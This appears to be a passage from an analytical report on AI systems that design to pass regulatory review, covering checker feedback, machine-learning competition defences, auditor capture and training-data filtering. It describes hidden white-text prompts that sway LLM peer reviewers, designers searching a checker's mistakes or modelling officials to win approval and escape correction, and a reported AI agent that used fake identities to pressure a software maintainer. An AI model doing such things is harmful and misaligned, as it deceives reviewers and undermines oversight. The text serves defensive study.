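A search for gaps may not need a language model. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, translated tax rules into a formal model and had simulated taxpayers search it for profitable sequences of actions, which exposed a loophole. Translating the rules was the hard part, and language models did not do it well enough. Once people have translated a rule, a restricted designer could run this kind of search with no information about officials. An optimiser could have found Volkswagen's trick in much the same way, from the published emissions test.

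Finding an ambiguity in a law is not enough to exploit it. In *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), a model flagged 312 ambiguities in 20 Greek laws, most often vague terms such as "reasonable timeframe". Repeated runs gave similar proportions of each type, which shows consistency but doesn't establish that the ambiguities are real or exploitable. To exploit "reasonable timeframe", a system would need a model of human behavior that predicts how long an official or a judge will tolerate a delay.

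Governments can use the same ability to correct laws. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an error in Estonian gambling-tax legislation that was costing the state about €2 million a month. A member of the public found it with a home-made AI checker, and the prime minister then suggested that parliament use such tools on its bills.

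### Writing for an automated reviewer

A designer that prepares a dossier can already use it to communicate with the person or program that reviews it. The best evidence on how someone might abuse this comes from scientific publishing, where some reviewers paste manuscripts into a language model and ask for a review. An author can hide instructions in the manuscript that the model will read but a person won't see, for example as white text on a white page.

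*Are We There Yet?* (2024) found that inserted text could make a model's review highly favourable. By the following year authors were trying it, and *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 manuscripts with hidden instructions, seven of them with identical wording. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested such attacks on several commercial models using 26 papers, and in some cases they were not very effective.

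Authors who hid prompts in their papers to influence LLM reviews needed very little institutional knowledge, but they did need to know how reviewers work in practice. Most journals and conferences forbid reviewers to have a model write their reviews, but *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) notes that reviewers do it anyway. An author who believed reviewers followed the policy would have no reason to hide a prompt.

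An agency can catch hidden text by comparing what its software extracts from a file with what a person sees on the page. It would be harder to catch a dossier whose visible wording happens to lead a particular model to judge it favorably. Every sentence in it could be true, and a human reader might notice nothing odd.

### Comments on proposed rules

American federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the significant ones before adopting it. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, a policy that stopped broadband companies from blocking or slowing websites. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021).

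The FCC repealed its net neutrality policy despite receiving millions of fake comments. The broadband industry had paid for a campaign in favour of repeal. About 8.5 million fake comments used real people's names and details without their consent (Law&Crime, *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*). Three marketing companies that had supplied comments agreed to pay $4.4 million, but the New York attorney general's investigation found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. About 7.7 million other comments apparently came from one California college student who opposed the repeal (The Daily Beast, *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*).

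In 2021, Farrell and Schneier's *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* pointed out that investigators had caught the scheme because it was crude, and warned that AI could produce comments that looked genuine. But crude methods persist. In August 2026, The Daily Beast's *Trump Busted Getting a Boost From Dead People* reported on a Bloomberg investigation of more than 12,000 comments to the US Labor Department. The comments followed five templates, and some carried the names of people who had died.

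A flood of comments can achieve less than people expect. Marcum and Paine (2026), both former federal officials, explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law focuses on the substance of the arguments and does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* argues that people alarmed by fake comments misunderstand the process, which is not a vote. An AI system that knew this area of law well would probably look for one sound technical objection rather than write a million letters, because a court can strike down a rule if the agency has not dealt with such an objection.

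The number of comments may matter more to a local board. In June 2025 Southern California's air quality board voted 7–5 against two rules meant to phase out gas heaters and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, which sells AI-powered campaigning software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). An agenda item normally attracts a handful. Staff wrote to a small sample of the senders, and three of the five who replied said they knew nothing about the message sent in their name. ZDNet Korea's *AI로 정부 정책에 영향력 행사...美 대기질 규제안 부결* reports that CiviClick says it contacted more than 500,000 residents and sent messages only for those who agreed.

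If the emails swayed even two members, they decided the outcome, but nobody has shown that they did. Agency insiders believed the emails had an effect. So did the consultant who ran the campaign, though he said so in a sponsored article and had a service to promote. One member who voted against the rules said she did so because of the cost to households. Wilkins also notes in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* that it isn't clear where the campaign used AI. The campaign certainly needed a client, a budget and a database of residents, and a language model can't supply any of these from information about how the board works.

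Some weaknesses can be exploited without any knowledge of officials. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on one proposal, and its count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. The agency that runs the site stopped asking for this number about two months after they publicised the flaw.

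### Is regulatory text hazardous?

Skeptics of restricting training data can argue that codes are public and that general models have already been trained on them. If so, leaving codes out of one system's training achieves little, because its owner can use another model or read the codes directly. Access and authority remain scarce, but governments are starting to give both to AI systems. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) discusses a US Department of Transportation plan to have Google's Gemini do most of the drafting of regulations. McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* reports that Virginia has required all its state agencies to use an AI tool that looks for rules to streamline. On this view, developers should worry much more about what a system may submit, sign or send than about what it was trained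 on.

Supporters of restriction can answer that knowing how people decide is what enables a technical optimiser to influence them. Before the Grenfell Tower fire, for example, the insulation makers gained from knowing which evidence certifiers would accept. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source software project.

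They can also argue that a model can't necessarily use information just because it is public. The tax schemes came from public sources that the models were almost certainly trained on, but the models could rarely reproduce them, probably because those sources leave out the details. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions in a written exam for Poland's procurement appeal board, even with access to earlier cases. These gaps in knowledge may close as models improve, so they are a weak basis for a safety plan.

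Some invented numbers make the disagreement clearer. Let $p_1$ to $p_4$ be the chances of completing the four steps, each given success at the ones before. The chance of influencing a decision is

$$P=p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4$$

Suppose a system without institutional knowledge has a 20% chance of finding an opening and a 50% chance of choosing a workable action, and that knowledge raises these to 80% and 90%. It has a 5% chance of being able to act if its developers give it no access, and a 40% chance of escaping correction:

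| | No access granted | Access granted |
|---|---|---|
| **Without institutional knowledge** | 0.2% | 4% |
| **With institutional knowledge** | 1.4% | 29% |

In this example, access to officials raises the risk twentyfold and knowledge raises it about sevenfold, so the doubters are right that access matters more. But withholding knowledge lowers the risk by 25 percentage points when a system has access, and by only about one point when it doesn't. Withholding knowledge is therefore most useful where developers can't keep a system away from officials.

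In the table, knowledge is assumed to have no effect on access. If a system could use what it knows about people to talk someone into submitting a document for it, its chance of acting might rise from 5% to 30%, and the 1.4% would become 8.6%. Supporters of restriction would expect an effect like this, and doubters a small one. Researchers could measure the effect by training two versions of a model, one without material on institutions, and giving both the same limited access to a mock agency staffed by people. They would count how often each version got a bad design approved and how often it gained unauthorized access. If the restricted version did just as well after an hour with a public library of codes, the doubters would have the better case.

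None of the experiments above makes this comparison, because every model in them was trained on general human writing. Even in the invented worlds, Qwen3 had the concepts of a deadline, a fine and a suspicious official, which a restricted designer might lack. A restricted designer also could not easily write 20,000 letters that sound like worried householders, though its owner could get them from another system.

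The results on searching written rules for gaps carry over better, because a system can do that search using a score and a formal rule. Liu and colleagues also warn about feeding the results of real-world use back into training. If developers retrained a restricted designer on the outcomes of its permit applications, each approval or refusal would give it a little information about the officials, and a refusal letter would give it much more. After thousands of applications, it could learn much of what its developers had left out.

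## Leaving compliance to a separate checker

One way to limit what a designer learns from officials is to separate design from compliance. The restricted designer proposes a design, and an external checker (a program, person or body that had no part in making the design) judges whether it complies. Someone passes part of that judgement back, and the designer revises. Without any feedback, the designer would learn nothing from officials, but it couldn't correct its mistakes either. It starts without a model of the checker, and how much of one it acquires depends on what feedback it receives and how often.

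### Four kinds of reply

Suppose the designer submits an escape calculation for an office floor, and the reviewer thinks it assumes that people leave their desks too quickly. The reply could take four forms:

| Reply | Example | Most it can convey | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | "Rejected" | 1 bit | Only that something is wrong |
| Failed clause | One of 500 numbered clauses | About 9 bits | Where to look in the published text |
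| Numerical margin | "37 seconds short", from 1,000 possible values | About 10 bits | How far to change the design |
| Free-text reasons | A 300-word letter | Roughly 2,000 bits | What the reviewer cares about, doubts and overlooks |

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A reply of *k* bits can take at most $2^k$ forms, so *n* replies together can take at most $(2^k)^n=2^{nk}$ forms and convey at most *nk* bits. The figure for the letter is based on about one bit per character, close to Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate for English. Much of a real letter would be about the design rather than the reviewer.

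Even single bits add up quickly. Say the shortest reaction delay the reviewer will believe is somewhere between 0 and 180 seconds. The designer tries 90 seconds, then 45 if the reviewer accepts or 135 if not, and keeps halving the range. After ten answers, the remaining range is

$$\frac{180}{2^{10}}\approx 0.18\text{ seconds}$$

or about one part in a thousand. The designer now has a small human model of this reviewer. It can use the shortest delay that will pass, however long the office workers really take. If the limit were in the published code, the same ten answers would give the designer nothing it couldn't have read.

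Shorter replies don't necessarily reveal less in total, because the designer needs more of them. For written rules, citing the failed clause is probably best, since it directs the designer to a public text instead of to the reviewer's opinions. Free text is more useful when no clause fits the problem. A developer could have a person read the letter and pass on only a new requirement, such as "assume a reaction delay of at least 120 seconds". This takes that person's time, and the designer loses the explanation, which might have helped it find a better solution.

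### In-loop and outer-loop optimisation

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish two ways a process can end up optimising for approval. In-loop optimisation happens when the system uses a model of its judges to choose between candidate designs before anyone sees them. Outer-loop optimisation happens when people reject a flawed design, debug the system and try again. *Thoughts on Human Models* treats the outer loop as less worrying because its pressure is weaker and the system encounters it less often. A system could use an internal model to compare a million candidates in the time its developers take to reject one.

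An automatic checker makes this difference less clear. If a restricted designer can query a compliance program 10,000 times overnight, the program can substitute for an internal model. Even a designer that knows nothing about people can then fit its output closely to the program's mistakes. The number of rounds of checking therefore matters, as well as what the designer knows at the start.

### A defence from machine-learning competitions

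Organisers of machine-learning competitions have faced the same problem. Competitors predict labels for a set of test examples, such as whether people will like each photograph, and a website scores the predictions against the hidden correct labels. Competitors can then adjust their predictions and try again, so their scores may improve even if their methods don't.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a competitor could exploit this without doing any real work. The competitor submits lists of random yes-or-no labels, keeps those that match at least half of the hidden labels, and combines them by majority vote on each label. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random lists, the combined list would match about 61% of the hidden labels, by a rough calculation. It would still be right only half the time on any other examples.

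Their defence, the Ladder mechanism, reports a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin η. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Their proof that this works counts bits. With a margin of 0.05 and *t* = 1,000 submissions, the whole sequence of replies fits in

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}+2\right)\log_2\frac{4t}{\eta}=22\times 16.3\approx 358\text{ bits}$$

Reporting every score to five decimal places could convey up to 16,600 bits. The competitor here gets much less information, so they can't fit the hidden labels closely unless the hidden set is small. In Blum and Hardt's experiments, a version that sets its own margin resisted the random-list attack. It also barely changed the rankings when they applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest, so honest competitors would have lost little.

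The defence is weaker against someone with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of hidden data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A firm could get the same advantage by submitting variants of a design through ten subsidiaries.

A more basic limit for compliance checks is that the Ladder only protects against fitting chance features of a particular sample of test cases. It would suit a simulator that tests a building against random fires, or an aircraft against random gusts. But if a reviewer trusts every report with a confident summary, that fault will affect every case they judge, and hiding small changes in the score won't remove it.

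### Searching for the checker's mistakes

A designer doesn't need to understand a checker to benefit from its errors. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad designs, and the designer submits 100 bad designs on which the checker's errors are independent. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

With 500 bad designs it is above 99%. A checker that looks very reliable on one submission can therefore be unreliable against a search.

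How much this matters depends on how common good designs are. Suppose the checker also accepts 90% of good designs. If half of all candidates are good, about 99% of the accepted ones will be good, no matter how many the designer submits. If only one candidate in 1,000 is good, about 8% of the accepted ones will be. The risk is therefore greatest on very hard problems, where people would also most want an exceptionally capable designer.

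Real designs aren't independent draws. A checker that correctly rejects one bad tank will probably reject a near copy, so the chance that at least one of 100 near copies passes is below 63%. But if the checker returns numerical margins, a designer can use them to move steadily towards one of the checker's mistakes instead of having to find it by luck.

The simplest defence is to limit the number of submissions. Allowing five instead of 100 reduces the chance that a bad design passes to 4.9%. But an honest designer that needs eight rounds to correct its work will fail. The limit also has to apply to each owner rather than each account, for the same reason as in the competitions.

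A checker can also hold back some test cases and run them only once, on the final design. American regulators did something like this with emissions tests after the Volkswagen scandal. Each case becomes less useful once a designer has seen the result, so someone has to keep producing new ones. The checker can reasonably keep test conditions secret, but not the requirements, because a firm can't be expected to follow a rule it isn't allowed to read.

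Requiring several independent checkers to accept a design can greatly reduce the risk of approving a bad one. If two checkers each wrongly accept 1% of bad designs, the chance that at least one of 100 bad designs gets past both is about 1%. But the owner pays for two reviews, and if each checker wrongly rejects 10% of good designs, only 81% of good designs pass both. The 1% figure also assumes that the checkers make mistakes independently. If a fifth of each checker's false acceptances come from a mistake they share, such as a textbook error both learned as students, the chance rises to about 19%.

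Letting the owner choose among checkers makes a bad design more likely to be approved. If five certifiers each independently accept 1% of bad designs and the owner needs only one certificate, a bad design has a 4.9% chance of getting one.

### Auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in India provides unusually good evidence on what happens when the owner chooses the checker. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential in the state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper, since the regulator could decertify a dishonest auditor. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000.

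Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half the plants for the new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
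- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

The researchers also commissioned repeat readings at some of the plants under the old system, so they could compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes:

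| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Audits that put particulates (soot and dust) at 75–100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

Under the old system, 59% of the repeat readings for particulates were above the limit, but only 7% of the auditors' were. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, they must have passed at least 88% of the violations. A plant with a checker like this has no need to search for its own mistakes. A single repeat reading could differ because it came some days after the audit, but the delay wouldn't explain why the auditors' figures clustered just below the limit.

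The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from better auditors joining the scheme. Plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

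The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. It also covered one industry-heavy state, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over elsewhere. But it is strong evidence that a separate checker is not enough. The old auditors had no part in running the plants, and most violations still got past them. A restricted designer wouldn't know how to shop for a lenient auditor, but its owner could do it on the designer's behalf.

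### The PIP breast implants

A checker can also fail by checking the wrong thing, as happened with the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). European law required a notified body to approve PIP's quality system before the company could sell implants, and TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, approved it from 1997. From about 2001, PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone gel instead of the medical gel specified in its approved documents.

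TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times over about a decade and always announced its visits. Before each one, staff hid the evidence of the unapproved gel. In March 2010, French health inspectors found the fraud, and the authorities took the implants off the market. By then, several hundred thousand women worldwide had received them. In 2013, a French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

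The dossier described an acceptable implant, so even a perfect review would have found nothing wrong. Purchase records might have revealed the fraud, because the company bought far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to examine such records, test products or make unannounced visits, unless they had evidence that a device might not comply. European rules adopted that year require unannounced audits at least once every five years.

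An honest restricted designer could have produced the approved design for PIP, and women would still have received implants filled with industrial gel. When a checker approves a design, someone also has to compare it with what the factory makes.

### Creating ignorance by filtering training data

The arrangement also assumes that the designer begins without institutional knowledge and acquires little of it later. If the designer is a system trained on human text, developers would first have to remove the relevant material from that text. Nobody appears to have tested this for knowledge of regulators, but researchers have done it for several other subjects since 2025.

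In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They compiled a list of suspicious terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. In the strictest version, they discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data. In another, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the last phase of training and kept those it classified as harmless. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

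The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the dangerous material when they couldn't compare several suggested answers. Their general abilities didn't noticeably suffer. They still lacked most of this knowledge after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of texts) with about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing biology. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, failed much sooner.

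The filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage that contained the answer. Developers of a restricted designer can therefore leave codes out of its training and supply the relevant clauses with each task. But a refusal letter reaches the designer in the same way. Three hundred million tokens would be about 750,000 letters of 300 words, while a single letter in the current task may be enough to show what one official wants. Developers could erase the designer's memory after each project, but it would then repeat mistakes that an earlier letter had explained.

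Filtering out whole documents is a crude method for regulatory material, since documents such as OSHA's manual for inspectors mix useful and risky content. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data, trying to remove models' knowledge of medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. A model trained on unfiltered data could match their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models.

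Developers can also concentrate the unwanted knowledge in parameters that they can remove after training. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), relearning the removed knowledge took as many fine-tuning steps as it did after strict data filtering.

### How long the ignorance lasts

More recent results are less encouraging about how long the effects of filtering last. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses but modelled other proteins about as well as before. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, for no more than about $80 in computing time for the largest model.

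Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on games in which nobody is ever in check, to test how much the models could work out from everything else they learned. When first given a position with a check, these models ranked the human player's move highest among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for fully trained models. The filtered models were much worse at recognising which moves were legal, but they had learned what a good reply looks like from positions without check.

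They also cut the programming language Rust to 3% of its normal share of the training text for a 7-billion-parameter model. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. After they restored the full text, it closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the training the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. In general, the better a model had become at other things, the less data it needed to regain the missing skill. But Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more fine-tuning to recover, so it isn't clear that relearning always gets easier as models improve.

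Fine-tuning results matter most when someone who holds the model wants to undo the filtering. A developer who wants the designer to stay ignorant can decline to retrain it and keep control of its parameters. An owner who expects to profit from faster approvals might retrain it. O'Brien and colleagues hope that the difficulty of collecting good material on biological weapons will slow attackers down, but this owner would find the data easily because the FDA publishes its refusal letters.

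The chess result is more relevant to a developer acting in good faith. A designer trained on codes, published intent statements and engineering reports might infer a lot about reviewers without reading about any. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies that a model can pick up almost anywhere. If they are right, developers could probably filter out the fact that a particular fire marshal never reads test results, but they would have much more trouble filtering out the idea that busy people skim long reports, unless they trained the designer on almost no human writing.

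### Which rules can become plain constraints

Neither the checker nor the filter is fully reliable, so the arrangement works best when the designer needs few replies. How many it needs depends on how many of the rules its developers can give it at the start as constraints on the design that it can test by itself.

Two questions seem useful for deciding whether to leave compliance with a rule to a separate checker: would competent reviewers with the same drawings reach the same verdict, and would the cheapest design that meets the rule still be acceptable? The second question matters because a capable designer will look for that design. Reviewers would agree on the result of the laboratory emissions test, but the cheapest design that passed it was not acceptable.

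| Rule | Can developers hand it over? |
|---|---|
| Minimum stair width; heat limit at a boundary | Yes, as a number |
| Size of a parking bay; fire scenarios | Yes, once people have written down the accepted interpretation |
| Independent review of software | Partly; the designer can prepare its files for review, but people have to do the reviewing |
| Emissions limit under a published test | Only with unpredictable tests as well |
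| A "safe and secure" play area; a structure "equivalent" to the code's | No, until an official has decided what would satisfy it |
| Whether the FDA will accept a walking test | No; someone has to ask the agency |

The second row covers a lot of ordinary engineering, and ARCHER's results there are encouraging. For the last two rows, a person could ask the authority before design begins and turn its answer into a project constraint, much as a fire engineering brief does. The designer would see the constraint, such as "test four columns for two hours", but not the conversation that produced it.

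This moves the model of humans from the designer to a person, who may be just as tempted to ask for whatever the official will approve. It also takes time. A conventional office block might need a handful of such answers, but an air taxi could need hundreds, and some would change as the design changed. The designer would then spend much of the project waiting for its intermediary, and the owner would have a strong reason to let the designer talk to the regulator directly.
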